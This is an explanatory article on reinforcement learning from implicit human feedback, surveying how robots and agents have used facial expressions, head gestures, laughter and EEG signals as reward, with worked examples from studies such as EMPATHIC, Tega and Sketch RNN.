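# Implicit human feedback from facial expressions, gestures and brain signals as reward

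## What implicit feedback is and how an agent can learn from it

Implicit human feedback is information people give about a machine's performance without meaning to teach the machine. Someone who watches a robot vacuum drive into the same chair leg for the third time may frown or shake her head. Her heart rate may change, and electrodes on her scalp may pick up a brief electrical response to the mistake. Researchers in robotics and brain-computer interfaces have tried to use such reactions as the signal a machine learns from. Most of them use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning.

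### Reinforcement learning and the human evaluator

In reinforcement learning a program or robot, the *agent*, finds out by trial and error which behaviour pays. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and chooses an *action*; the surroundings change, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to enlarge the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

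return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey, starts from this scheme, called a Markov decision process.

For example, a robot might have to carry coffee to a desk. The state is the robot's position and the level of coffee in the cup, and the designer has set a reward of +10 for reaching the desk and −4 for a spill. The short route passes between two chairs and takes two steps, but the robot spills some coffee on the first. The long route takes four steps without a spill. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 and the long route 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the better policy takes the long route. If the designer had set the reward for a spill to −1, the short route would have a return of 8, and the better policy would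 take it and spill coffee.

Someone has to choose the −4. A video game comes with a score, but a household robot should suit its household, and the owners could hardly write down a value for each spilled drop. They can still judge what they see the robot do. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person evaluates the agent's actions as it works. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) write in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is then in the teacher's mind, and the agent receives only the teacher's evaluations. A widely used method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. The trainer presses buttons for good and bad, the program fits a model that predicts her evaluation of any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The trainer need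 not be able to do the task herself. Her button press is *explicit feedback*, an evaluation that she gives on purpose.

### Where the line runs

A person's reaction is *implicit feedback* when it carries information about the agent's performance but the person did not intend it to teach. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) similarly applies the term to facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other signals "not aimed at explicit communication".

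Other papers classify feedback differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates what a person intends (to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or nothing at all) from the form in which she expresses it. It classes the form as implicit whenever software needs a statistical model to turn the signal into a number, so a spoken complaint to the robot counts as implicit even though it is deliberate. Only its category of feedback without intention, whose example is a grimace at a robot that is cleaning badly, matches the definition above. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) classifies feedback by medium: buttons are explicit, faces and voices are implicit, and biological signals such as brain activity or heart rate are "intrinsic". The medium matters to an engineer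 because a face requires a camera and brain activity requires an electrode cap. But a frown and a brain response to an error raise the same question of meaning, because the person has addressed neither of them to the machine.

Silence is also called implicit feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied trainers who could reward, punish or do nothing, and modelled what doing nothing means. Their trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she thinks correct and μ⁻ after one she thinks wrong, and she misjudges an action with probability ε. Silence therefore follows a correct action with probability (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻. If she mostly rewards and seldom punishes (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) and misjudges one action in twenty, she stays silent after 14 percent of correct actions and 86 percent of wrong ones, so her silence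 is strong evidence of a mistake. Of 227 training sessions in two online studies, 125 followed this reward-focused pattern and only 6 the opposite one, in which silence means approval. In 93 the trainers usually responded to both kinds of action, and in 3 they rarely responded at all. These counts count against treating non-response as silent agreement, a reading that Metz and colleagues mention as possible. But they come from teaching, where the trainer chooses not to press a button, whereas an onlooker whose face stays still may not have decided anything.

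Designers of search engines and recommender systems call clicks and viewing time implicit feedback, but it is less clear whether they count as implicit feedback in the sense used here. People don't click on links to train a search engine, so a click would count if intention were the only criterion. But a click is a choice that serves the person's own ends, and a program can interpret it by modeling which of the available options someone with given preferences would choose. A frown isn't chosen from a set of options, so interpreting it takes a different kind of model.

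### Hard cases

When a trainer smiles at good moves because an experimenter told her to, she is deliberately signalling approval, so the feedback is explicit. This is true even though the same camera and software can read both her smile and an involuntary one. Li and colleagues created a similar situation at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained an agent to play a Mario game. They told some visitors that facial expressions would train the agent alongside key presses, and those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions. Only the key presses had any effect, but the exaggerated expressions were still explicit feedback because the visitors meant them to teach the agent.

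Feedback can still be implicit when people know they are being filmed. Cui and colleagues told their participants that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" but not how they planned to use the recordings. Some participants may have controlled their expressions a little, but they weren't trying to teach an agent. Metz and colleagues note that implicit feedback need not be unconscious, since a person can notice that she is frowning and keep frowning without directing the frown at anyone. But if she learns or guesses that the agent adjusts to her face, she has a reason to put on expressions. Cui and colleagues paid people in proportion to the agent's earnings, so a participant who guessed this would have had a financial reason to do so. People can also give both kinds of feedback in one session. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed the faces of 72 people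 who were using key presses to teach a small humanoid robot to be a better teammate in a video game. The key presses were explicit feedback, while the facial expressions, which nobody had asked for, were implicit.

Some people nod steadily at whatever they watch, with no intention to teach. If they nod as often after bad moves as after good ones, their nods carry no information about performance and are not feedback. Only data can show which nods are uninformative in this way. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) reports smiles and nods after a robot's correct behaviour and frowns and averted gaze after its mistakes, but also incongruent reactions that made the two cases harder to tell apart. In the recordings of Cui and colleagues, nods tended to accompany good events, while smiles were common but did not reliably accompany either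 good or bad events.

### The formal problem

To tell an informative nod from an idle one, a learner needs a probability: how likely is this reaction, given what the agent did and what the person wants? Cui and colleagues build their formal problem around that quantity. They call it learning from implicit human feedback and write it as

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩.

Five of the symbols come from ordinary reinforcement learning. S and A are the sets of states and actions, T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ is the discount factor. Rᴴ is the reward function of the human H, and the agent never observes its values, even after acting. Xᴴ is the set of possible observations of the person, such as a stretch of video. The observation function Ξ gives the probability of observing x in Xᴴ, given a trajectory of states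 and actions and the person's hidden reward function. The agent aims to maximise the return under Rᴴ.

The observations arrive asynchronously with the agent's actions. A camera may deliver thirty frames a second whether or not the agent has moved. A frown may come some time after a collision, or shortly before it if the person sees it coming, and nothing in the video marks which step the frown belongs to. The state also has to include more than the task, because it must cover whatever makes a frown more likely, such as the person's expectations. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays fixed, but that the person's reactions can change over time as she revises her idea of the task and of the agent's policy.

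All this resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that cannot see the whole state. Such an agent can keep a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in, and revise it with every observation. In learning from implicit feedback the unknown is the reward function, so the belief ranges over possible reward functions. The coffee robot might consider just two: either its owner hates spills, or she cares only about speed. It starts at even odds. Say that an owner who hates spills winces at 60 percent of them, and an owner who cares only about speed at 20 percent. After one spill and one wince, the probability that this owner hates spills is

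(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A second wince, if independent of the first, raises the probability to 0.9. If there had been no wince after the first spill, the probability would have fallen from one half to one third.

The difficulty is that the agent does not start out with the 60 and the 20, which make up the observation function. Cui and colleagues learn the link in the opposite direction, from reaction to reward. They film people watching a task whose rewards the experimenters have set, pay the people according to those rewards, and train a neural network to predict the reward from the face. A function from a measured reaction to a reward, or to some other measure of performance, is called a *reaction mapping*. Theirs takes no information about the task as input, so they can try it on a second task.

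### Three uses of a decoded reaction

The simplest design treats the decoded reaction as the reward itself. A wince counts −1, its absence 0, and the agent maximises the sum. Poole and Lee give the general form as r′ = r + βh, where r is whatever reward the task already supplies, h is the human feedback and β is its weight. If the task supplies no reward, h takes the place of r. For example, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used feedback decoded from the electroencephalogram (EEG, the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp) to train a simulated robot for each of 12 subjects, and compared these agents with others trained on a sparse reward, which arrives only at rare events, or a dense one, which arrives at most steps. Late in training, between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, the agents with brain feedback matched the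 dense-reward agents for several subjects, including some whose signals the software decoded poorly. Several out of twelve is a modest result, but it suggests that quite noisy feedback can still be useful. The design's weakness is that the agent's only goal is to reduce decoded winces, so any behaviour that prevents them meets the objective.

The coffee robot with its two hypotheses treats a wince as evidence about what its owner wants, with no value of its own. Once the belief has reached 0.99, the robot takes the long way round, and further winces hardly change its behaviour. Cui and colleagues chose this design for their live test, in which the agent held a probability for each possible ranking of three kinds of object and followed a nearly optimal policy for the most probable ranking. Loftin and colleagues similarly treat explicit feedback as a message from the trainer instead of a quantity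 to accumulate. This design depends on the model of how people react. If the figures of 60 and 20 are wrong, the robot can assign a very high probability to the wrong reward function.

A designer can also keep the task's own reward and use reactions as training labels. A model learns to predict whether a person would smile or wince at a given action in a given state, and its predictions steer what the agent tries. In the version that Poole and Lee call action biasing, the agent picks the action with the largest value of

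Q(s, a) + βĥ(s, a),

where Q is its own estimate of the return and ĥ is the predicted feedback. Cui and colleagues describe a relative of this method by Zadok and colleagues, who modelled the probability that a human demonstrator would smile and biased the agent towards behaviour with a high predicted probability, which improved its exploration. If β shrinks to zero during training, the reactions affect only where the agent looks, and the task's reward settles what it finally does. Bad labels then mostly waste time. If β stays large they can alter the final policy as well, and not much separates the method from using reactions as reward.

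### What researchers gain and what they concede

People tire of pressing buttons to give feedback. Li and colleagues point to several TAMER studies in which trainers gave a lot of feedback early on and very little afterwards. Fatigue may not be the only reason. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues describe "diminishing returns" as a sensible strategy, in which the trainer praises a good action less and less as the agent adopts it, and so never has to announce that training is over. Either way, the agent gets less feedback. Button presses and similar methods are also hard to use in real time or at high frequency, according to a 2025 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*. People react whether or not they are trying to teach, and they can do so while doing other work. Poole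 and Lee imagine a person demonstrating a task while her brain's responses to her own mistakes label the demonstration, which she could hardly do with a button at the same time.

Cui and colleagues, however, expect implicit feedback to carry less information than explicit feedback in the same amount of time, and perhaps to be harder to interpret. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Implicit feedback still looks worthwhile if people keep reacting after they stop pressing buttons, but there is little evidence that they do. Candon and colleagues measured expressiveness by adding up the activity of facial action units, which are single coded movements of the facial muscles. Their participants played six games, in some of which the robot crossed to the human's side of the screen to help. Participants' faces were less active during these visits in the last two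 games than in the middle two. The robot visited only once per game by then, which makes the comparison less clear, but activity had already dropped between its first visit in game three and its third in game four, while its pattern of visits stayed the same. In a second dataset, 40 people photographed by a robot became slightly less expressive over 24 robot actions.

Poole and Lee call the evidence inconclusive on whether brain signals provide feedback faster and more consistently than buttons do. Cui and colleagues' claim that implicit feedback adds no burden for the user doesn't carry over easily from cameras to EEG, because the user has to wear electrodes.

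## Facial expressions and head movements as reward

A camera is easier for the user than an electrode cap, but it produces images, and a reward must be a single number tied to something the agent did. Software converts the images into a reward in steps. The systems below differ most in the last step, which assigns a value to a facial movement.

### From video frame to number

Cui and colleagues run each frame of video through OpenFace 2.0, a toolkit that finds the face and estimates its facial action units. These are numbered movements such as lowering the brows (unit 4), raising the lip corners (unit 12) and blinking (unit 45). OpenFace detects whether each of 18 units is present and estimates the intensity of 17 of them, which makes 35 numbers per frame. It also estimates head pose, which is the head's position relative to the camera and its rotation about three axes.

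The pose itself is of little use because it depends on where the camera is and how the person sits. Cui and colleagues therefore subtract a running average of the pose from each new measurement, which leaves only the movement. A nod then appears as an oscillation in the up-and-down rotation, and a head shake as one in the left-and-right rotation. They detect these oscillations by applying a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames to measure the strength of each frequency in the signal.

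A single frame may show only a blink or half a word, so the next step is to group frames into a window. Cui and colleagues first merge several consecutive frames into one by keeping the largest value of each measurement, which preserves a short frown that averaging would dilute. They then join 13 merged frames, giving 13 × 35 = 455 numbers for the facial muscles and another 702 for the head. A neural network uses these 1,157 numbers to make a prediction about reward. The window that worked best started at the event and continued after it, so each prediction arrives late.

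### Fixed values for recognised emotions

The simplest way to turn an expression into a number is a hand-written rule that counts a happy face as a reward and an unhappy one as a punishment. Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot. A person watched the robot learn and showed approval or disapproval by making faces at a camera. Software classed each expression as positive or negative, and the program added the result to the reward the robot already got from its surroundings. The robot learned the task faster than one without a human observer. Li and colleagues point out that the values were predefined and that the person wore nine facial stickers to help the software. The person was also playing a parent teaching a child, so the expressions were explicit feedback.

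In 2016 Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, took a fixed rule into three preschool classrooms. Thirty-four children aged three to five played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet together with Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear. A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimates valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an expression looks, from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100). With v for valence and e for engagement, the robot's reward was

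r = 0.4 × (v + 100)/2 + 0.6 × e.

A mildly pleased and fairly attentive child, with v = 20 and e = 50, yields 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54. With the weights the designers chose, three extra points of valence make up for one lost point of engagement. The robot could respond with one of six emotional displays, including excitement, frustration and a yawn, or do nothing. It kept an estimate of the return for each of these seven actions in each of 24 states. A state combined the child's valence and engagement with whether she had just used the tablet and whether her last answer was right.

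Gordon and colleagues analyzed 18 of the 34 children. They excluded seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Between the first and the last session, valence rose by 7 points among the nine children whose robot adapted to them and fell by 18 among the nine whose robot kept its initial policy. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the groups are small, and the adapting robots' policies were still changing after seven sessions. Valence was also part of the reward, so its rise shows that the robot increased something it was trained to increase. The children learned some Spanish, mostly the words that the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues report no comparison of vocabulary between the two groups.

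In their data, the yawn was the only non-verbal display by the robot that changed engagement, and it lowered engagement while raising valence. The robot's gestures could therefore hardly change engagement, which made up more than half of the reward. A cheerful child also produces a high reward whatever the robot does. According to Li and colleagues, Leite and colleagues avoided this second problem in a chess-playing robot by using the change in the child's valence from before the robot's response to after it as the reward.

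Later systems still used fixed rules. DQN-TAMER (2018), for example, fed the output of an existing emotion classifier into TAMER. Cui and colleagues object that such rules are not fitted to the task. The designer has to know in advance how much a smile indicates about reward, and in Cui and colleagues' own recordings smiles indicated very little.

### Predicting the trainer's key presses

A designer who doesn't know what reward value to give a smile can estimate it from data if the recorded faces are labeled. Li and colleagues had such labels because the visitors who trained their Mario agent pressed keys for good and bad feedback while their faces were recorded. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the instructions or whose data had other faults. The remaining 498 of the 561 participants supplied 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative examples.

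For each example, Li and colleagues took two seconds of video, one before the key press and one after. They warped every face onto an average frontal face, so that the eyes and mouth always fell on the same pixels, and gave a neural network the greyscale images rather than action units. One part of the network summarises each image, and a second, recurrent part processes the sequence and outputs "positive" or "negative". They tested the network only on people whose faces were not in the training data.

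Besides the instruction about facial expressions, which only some visitors received, the experiment varied competition: some saw a leaderboard with the scores of the relatives or friends who were training their own agents in the same room. The network identified the sign of the key press with the following accuracy:

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use key presses only | 66% | 73% |
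| Told that faces also train the agent | 70% | 78% |

Random guessing gave 50 or 51 percent. The instruction added 4 or 5 points and the leaderboard 7 or 8, so giving people a stake in the outcome seems to improve decoding more than asking them to be expressive. The upper row matters for implicit feedback, because these visitors had no reason to make faces for the agent's benefit. With a leaderboard, their faces were at least as easy to read as the more deliberate expressions of instructed visitors who trained without one. Measurements of 512 tracked points on the face are consistent with this. Competition increased movement over almost the whole face, while the instruction without competition increased it mainly around the mouth.

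Only key presses had trained the agents in the museum, so Li and colleagues later tested learning from faces in simulation. They replayed each visitor's session, replaced every key press with the sign that the network had predicted from the face, and trained a new agent on the altered record. In three of the four conditions, these agents did only a little better than agents given random feedback. In the condition with both leaderboard and instruction, they scored about 10, against about 20 for agents that learned from the true signs. Both scores are low, since finishing a level is worth 100 points.

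The simulation made decoding easier because the key presses had already marked the moments to look at, and the network only had to classify the feedback as good or bad. A live system would also have to detect that a reaction was under way and that it concerned the agent. But the simulation also made learning harder, because the actions in the replay came from an agent trained by key presses. The visitors never saw the simulated agent's own mistakes, so they could not react to them. Even perfect decoding of whether feedback was positive or negative would not have been enough. When trainers went on to teach harder tricks, performance dropped, and it recovered only with the original feedback, in which several presses could add up to a stronger signal. Li and colleagues suggest predicting a graded value instead of just the sign.

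### A value function over the face

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) uses the user's face as the agent's state rather than as its reward, which comes from a button. The task imitates a prosthetic hand. The agent picks one of several grips for an object and then moves forward to grasp it. A user who saw the wrong grip could press the button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start. Every other step gave 0. Software located 68 points on the user's face and kept the 23 on the eyebrows and mouth. The agent received only these 23 points, with no information about the object or the grip.

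At first the hand moves forward regardless of the user's expression, and a button press penalizes the move if the grip is wrong. The learning rule then lowers the estimated return of moving forward when the user looks neutral or sad. Moving forward when the user looks pleased brings no penalty, so its estimated return stays near zero. After enough repetitions, the agent switches grips until the user looks pleased, and only then moves the hand forward.

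Veeriah and colleagues compared this agent with one that received the identity of the object and the grip but not the face. With five grips and a new object in each of 15 episodes, the agent without the face needed 623.6 button presses on average and the face-valuing agent needed 137.4, or about 42 and 9 per episode. This setup favours face valuing, because the other agent received each new object as an unfamiliar label and could not use what it had learned about earlier objects. In an easier version with two grips, the agent without the face did better.

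All the data came from one well-trained user, who did not know which agent was running but had instructions to make simple, repeatable expressions, so the feedback was again explicit. Cui and colleagues add that the agent's policy depends only on the user's face. The agent never learns which grip suits which object, so the user has to approve every grasp for as long as they use the system.

### EMPATHIC: onlookers with money at stake

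Cui and colleagues wanted to get labels without any effort from the person, such as pressing keys or posing smiles. Their framework, EMPATHIC, therefore takes its labels from the task's known rewards and relies on onlookers' pay to make them care about those rewards.

Each of 17 observers, mostly computer science students, began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to hire a simulated taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi, called Robotaxi, drove around an 8-by-8 grid. It earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The experimenters adjusted the chips after each session and exchanged them for a gift card at the end. Observers first drove the taxi themselves to learn the task. They also chose how it looked, which was meant to make them care about it. After every pickup or collision, the taxi chose at random whether to head for passengers,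 roadblocks or parked cars, and at each step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. Cui and colleagues hoped that these changes would surprise the observers and provoke more reactions.

Before they relied on a network, the six researchers tested whether they could read the faces themselves. They watched part of one session from each observer, with coloured squares in place of the objects, and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which here is the number of pairs of objects in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the three possible pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random rankings average 0. The six researchers averaged 0.209. The best of them scored 0.569, significantly better than chance, and one scored −0.176. Someone who always recognised the passenger but guessed at random between the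 two kinds of collision would average 0.67. The faces contained information about reward, but people who knew the study thoroughly had trouble extracting it.

The network first encodes the facial and head measurements separately, joins the two, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. Training minimises the loss

L = −y · log softmax(z) − λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖₂.

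In the first term, y is the true reward and z is the network's raw output, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The term is small when the true reward has a high probability. The second term does the same after merging −1 and −5 into a single negative class, whose probability is the sum of theirs, and so adds a penalty for getting the sign wrong. Suppose the true reward is −1 and the network gives it a probability of 0.35. If −5 has a probability of 0.45 and +6 has 0.20, the first two terms add up to 1.50, with the weight λ₁ = 2 that Cui and colleagues used. If those two probabilities are swapped, the total is 2.25.

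The third term belongs to an auxiliary task. Two of the researchers had watched the videos without seeing the taxi and marked seven gestures: smile, pout, raised eyebrows, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. They also marked whether each looked positive, negative or neutral. The network has to reproduce these marks (a) in a second output (o), which pushes it towards features that people find meaningful. This is valuable because there were only 17 observers. A larger network that learned directly from the pixels, without OpenFace, learned nothing useful, and Cui and colleagues put this down partly to the small amount of data.

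#### From probabilities to a ranking

The coffee robot in the previous section knew how probable a wince was under each hypothesis about its owner. The EMPATHIC network works the other way round and estimates how probable each reward is, given the face. To combine its outputs over a session, Cui and colleagues use

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m),

where m is a candidate ranking of the objects, q the event and x the reaction.

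Take two candidates that start out equally probable. Under m₁, the true ranking, a passenger is worth +6, a roadblock −1 and a parked car −5. Under m₂ the passenger is worth −1 and the roadblock +6, while the parked car stays at −5. The taxi hits a roadblock and the observer frowns. Say the network now gives +6 a probability of 0.20, −1 a probability of 0.45 and −5 a probability of 0.35. If m₁ is true, the event was a −1, so m₁ receives a weight of 0.45. If m₂ is true, the event was a +6, so m₂ receives 0.20. The new probability of m₁ is

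(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.69.

Next the taxi picks up a passenger and the observer nods. The network gives +6 a probability of 0.50, −1 a probability of 0.30 and −5 a probability of 0.20. The weights are therefore 0.50 for m₁ and 0.30 for m₂, which raises the probability of m₁ to 0.79. A collision with a parked car would not change this probability, because both rankings assign it −5. But if the observer laughs at the next roadblock and the network returns the same probabilities as for the nod, the misleading laugh cancels the effect of the nod and m₁ drops back to 0.69. The update also assumes that the three rewards were about equally frequent in the training recordings. Otherwise the network would favour the most frequent reward, and the update would favour rankings that assign that reward to whatever the taxi hit.

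The real system compares all six possible rankings. Cui and colleagues also started it with beliefs that favoured particular rankings, and it recovered the true ranking from four of six starting points. The hardest starting point was a 90 percent belief in the ranking that swaps the roadblock and the parked car. This fits the recordings, in which observers' gestures looked much the same after a $1 loss and a $5 loss.

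#### Results

For the main test, Cui and colleagues set aside one session from each observer. The rankings inferred from these sessions were significantly better than chance, both when the network was trained with the auxiliary task (p = 0.0024) and when it was not (p = 0.0207). The network was trained on other sessions from the same 17 people, so this result does not show whether it works for new observers.

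The only evidence on people new to the system comes from the ten sessions of the live test. The taxi earned more than a random policy would in nine of them. In seven, the ranking that ended with the highest probability was one that leads to optimal driving. Two of the six possible rankings do so, because they put passengers first, so a random pick would succeed about one time in three. The probability settled firmly on those two rankings in only three sessions. Cui and colleagues suspect that the results were worse because the pandemic forced them to hold these sessions at home with friends, who got no pay and no practice drive. This is plausible, since pay was their main way of making observers care about the taxi's earnings.

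Cui and colleagues then tried the mapping on a different task. Fourteen of the observers watched a robot arm put objects into a recycling bin, with $2 for each can and a loss of $1 for anything else. An arm movement takes much longer than a taxi's step, so they kept only the network's positive-or-negative output and averaged it over the whole movement. They then averaged the scores over all observers, and the resulting ranking of eight movements agreed well with their true returns (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The scores lay between 0.045 and 0.163, so even the best movement came out as mostly negative. The scores could be used to compare movements, but a robot that took them at face value would have treated every movement as bad.

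Cui and colleagues also tried to predict quantities that would be more useful to a learner, such as whether an action was the best one available or how much return it would lead to. None of these attempts beat a constant guess on new data. They attribute this to the face hardly changing from one time step to the next while the label does. The mapping therefore works only for moments when the agent has just hit or collected something. In Robotaxi, the agent can detect those moments itself. A robot tidying a kitchen has no comparable list of events, and it would first have to find out which of its actions the person had noticed.

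### Sketches and exploration

When people look at one sketch at a time, it is clear which one they are reacting to. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, quality ratings rose with contentment (r = 0.58) and amusement (0.55) in the viewer's face, and fell with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). Jaques and colleagues then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches, and measured each expression relative to that person's average face. Sketch RNN starts each drawing from 128 random numbers. One network learned to predict the expression from these numbers. Another learned to shift the numbers towards sketches for which the first predicted more amusement and contentment and less concentration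 and sadness.

They tested the new sketches double-blind with 76 viewers, who showed significantly more amusement and less sadness than with the original program's sketches. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly. In a separate test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and chose the new one 2,843 times and the old one 1,770 times. These choices are better evidence than the smiles, since the program had not been optimised for them. If it had only learned to make drawings that were funny because they were bad, viewers would have smiled more without preferring the new sketches. That was a real possibility, because some viewers smiled at scribbles, or at their own face in the webcam window. The method evidently worked despite a good deal of such noise, with 63 to 69 recorded reactions per kind of object.

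Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used smiles to guide exploration. Five people drove a simulated car through a maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them. A network learned to predict from the view ahead the probability that the driver was smiling. The car already had a policy that imitated a human driver and scored five steering angles. Zadok and colleagues increased each angle's score by six times the smile probability predicted for the view in that direction, and the car took the angle with the highest total. This is action biasing that uses a policy's scores instead of estimated returns.

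The car with the predicted-smile reward drove for an average of 80 seconds before it hit something, compared with 53 seconds for the imitation policy alone, and covered 1,059 square metres per run instead of 727. It covered slightly less ground per second than the imitation policy (13.3 square metres against 13.8), so the gain came from crashing later rather than searching more widely. A version whose added reward imitated the body's stress responses lasted even longer, 88 seconds, but covered only 953 square metres. The human drivers were smiling at their own driving, with no agent to judge. The network therefore learned which views go with smiles, which is a general preference for certain surroundings and contains no information about how well the car is doing.

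### Since 2020

All of these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Cui and colleagues listed what remained to be tried: observers who are busy with something else, tasks in which the good or bad effects of an action appear much later, and gaze and gestures alongside the face. The 2024 REACT dataset comes closer to the first condition because it recorded the faces of people who were playing a game themselves. Robot learning from implicit feedback has meanwhile continued with other sensors. Two 2025 projects, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, rely on EEG.

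## Gestures, gaze, posture and laughter as reward

People also react with the rest of the body. They step back from a robot that comes too close, look away from one that bores them and laugh at one that is funny. A few robots have used such signals as reward, but much of the research only detects that a person has reacted to a mistake.

### Distance, gaze and timing

When two people talk, they adjust their distance and eye contact mostly without thinking about it. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot a similar ability. The robot measured small body signals from its human partner and used them to adjust its distance, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements.

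Distance and speed are continuous, so a robot can't keep a separate estimate of the return for every possible value, as the tutoring robot Tega did for its seven actions. A policy-gradient method changes the values directly. In a simple version, the robot tries one value slightly above the current one and one slightly below it, and then updates

θ ← θ + α (R₊ − R₋) / (θ₊ − θ₋),

where θ is the current value, θ₊ and θ₋ are the two trial values, R₊ and R₋ are the average rewards they brought, and α sets the size of the step. Say a robot stands 100 cm from people, and their body signals give an average reward of 0.7 at 105 cm and 0.5 at 95 cm. The reward rises by 0.02 per centimetre, so with α = 100 the robot moves back to 102 cm. It has to average over several interactions at each distance, because people also fidget and look away for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot.

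Mitsunaga and colleagues report that their robot adapted to individual preferences in an experiment with twelve people. Those preferences concern comfort, so they are probably easier to read from the body than a person's opinion on whether the robot fetched the right tool.

Other robots used gaze and posture to measure engagement. *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chess-playing robot of Leite and colleagues used gaze as well as smiles, and that a storytelling robot estimated engagement from gestures and posture. However, engagement does not necessarily mean approval, since a person will also watch closely if a robot is about to drop a glass.

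### Laughter and smiles

Weber and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn someone's sense of humour from laughter and smiles alone. Their robot, a Reeti, could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make sounds, or combine a face with a joke or a sound. It learned which category to choose and then picked an item from that category at random, so that it would not keep repeating its most successful joke.

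A webcam and commercial software estimated the probability that the listener was smiling. A microphone recorded her voice, and a classifier decided whether each voiced second was speech or laughter. On people whose voices were not in its training data, the classifier recognised laughter with 84% accuracy. Both estimates arrived 2.5 times a second, and the reward for an action was

R = ½ · (average smile score) + ½ · (average laughter score).

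The averages began at the punchline, or at the start of the action if it had none. Weber and colleagues left out the laughter detector's zeros from when nobody was laughing, which gives laughter more weight. For example, say ten measurements follow a punchline, the smile score averages 0.5, and the listener laughs only during the last four, with a score of 0.8. Over all ten, laughter would average 0.32 and the reward would be 0.41. Without the six zeros, laughter averages 0.8 and the reward is 0.65. A laugh with the same score that lasted only one measurement would also give 0.65, so the reward does not depend on how long people laugh.

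The current smile and laughter scores also served as the robot's state, so it could learn to treat an amused listener differently from a bored one. It tried every category once, then chose the one with the highest estimated return, except for one choice in ten made at random.

Each of 24 students sat through two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Half met the learning robot first. Over both sessions, the two robots received about the same average reward. Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, with 12 people per robot, and there the learning robot did better (p = 0.02). They think first impressions explain why this advantage disappeared over both sessions, since people who had met the learning robot first stayed more amused when the random one took over. But the same pattern would appear if the 12 people who started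 with the learning robot laughed more easily than the other 12. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but this does not rule out that explanation.

At the end, 54% of the students preferred the robot they had met last and 25% the one they had met first, regardless of version. On some questions they rated the random robot higher. Weber and colleagues think this is because it varied its actions more, while the learning robot kept returning to the same categories. The learning robot's state included only how amused the listener was, which is a design flaw for a comedian because a joke's effect depends on what the audience has just heard.

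### Commands and reactions

Some systems combine laughter with deliberate signals. Weber and colleagues describe a robot comedian by Knight and colleagues that estimated the audience's enjoyment from the noise of laughter and applause. Spectators also held up green or red cards and answered direct questions about what they liked. The cards and answers are explicit feedback, while laughter is mostly implicit. Applause is closer to explicit feedback because people clap to show approval.

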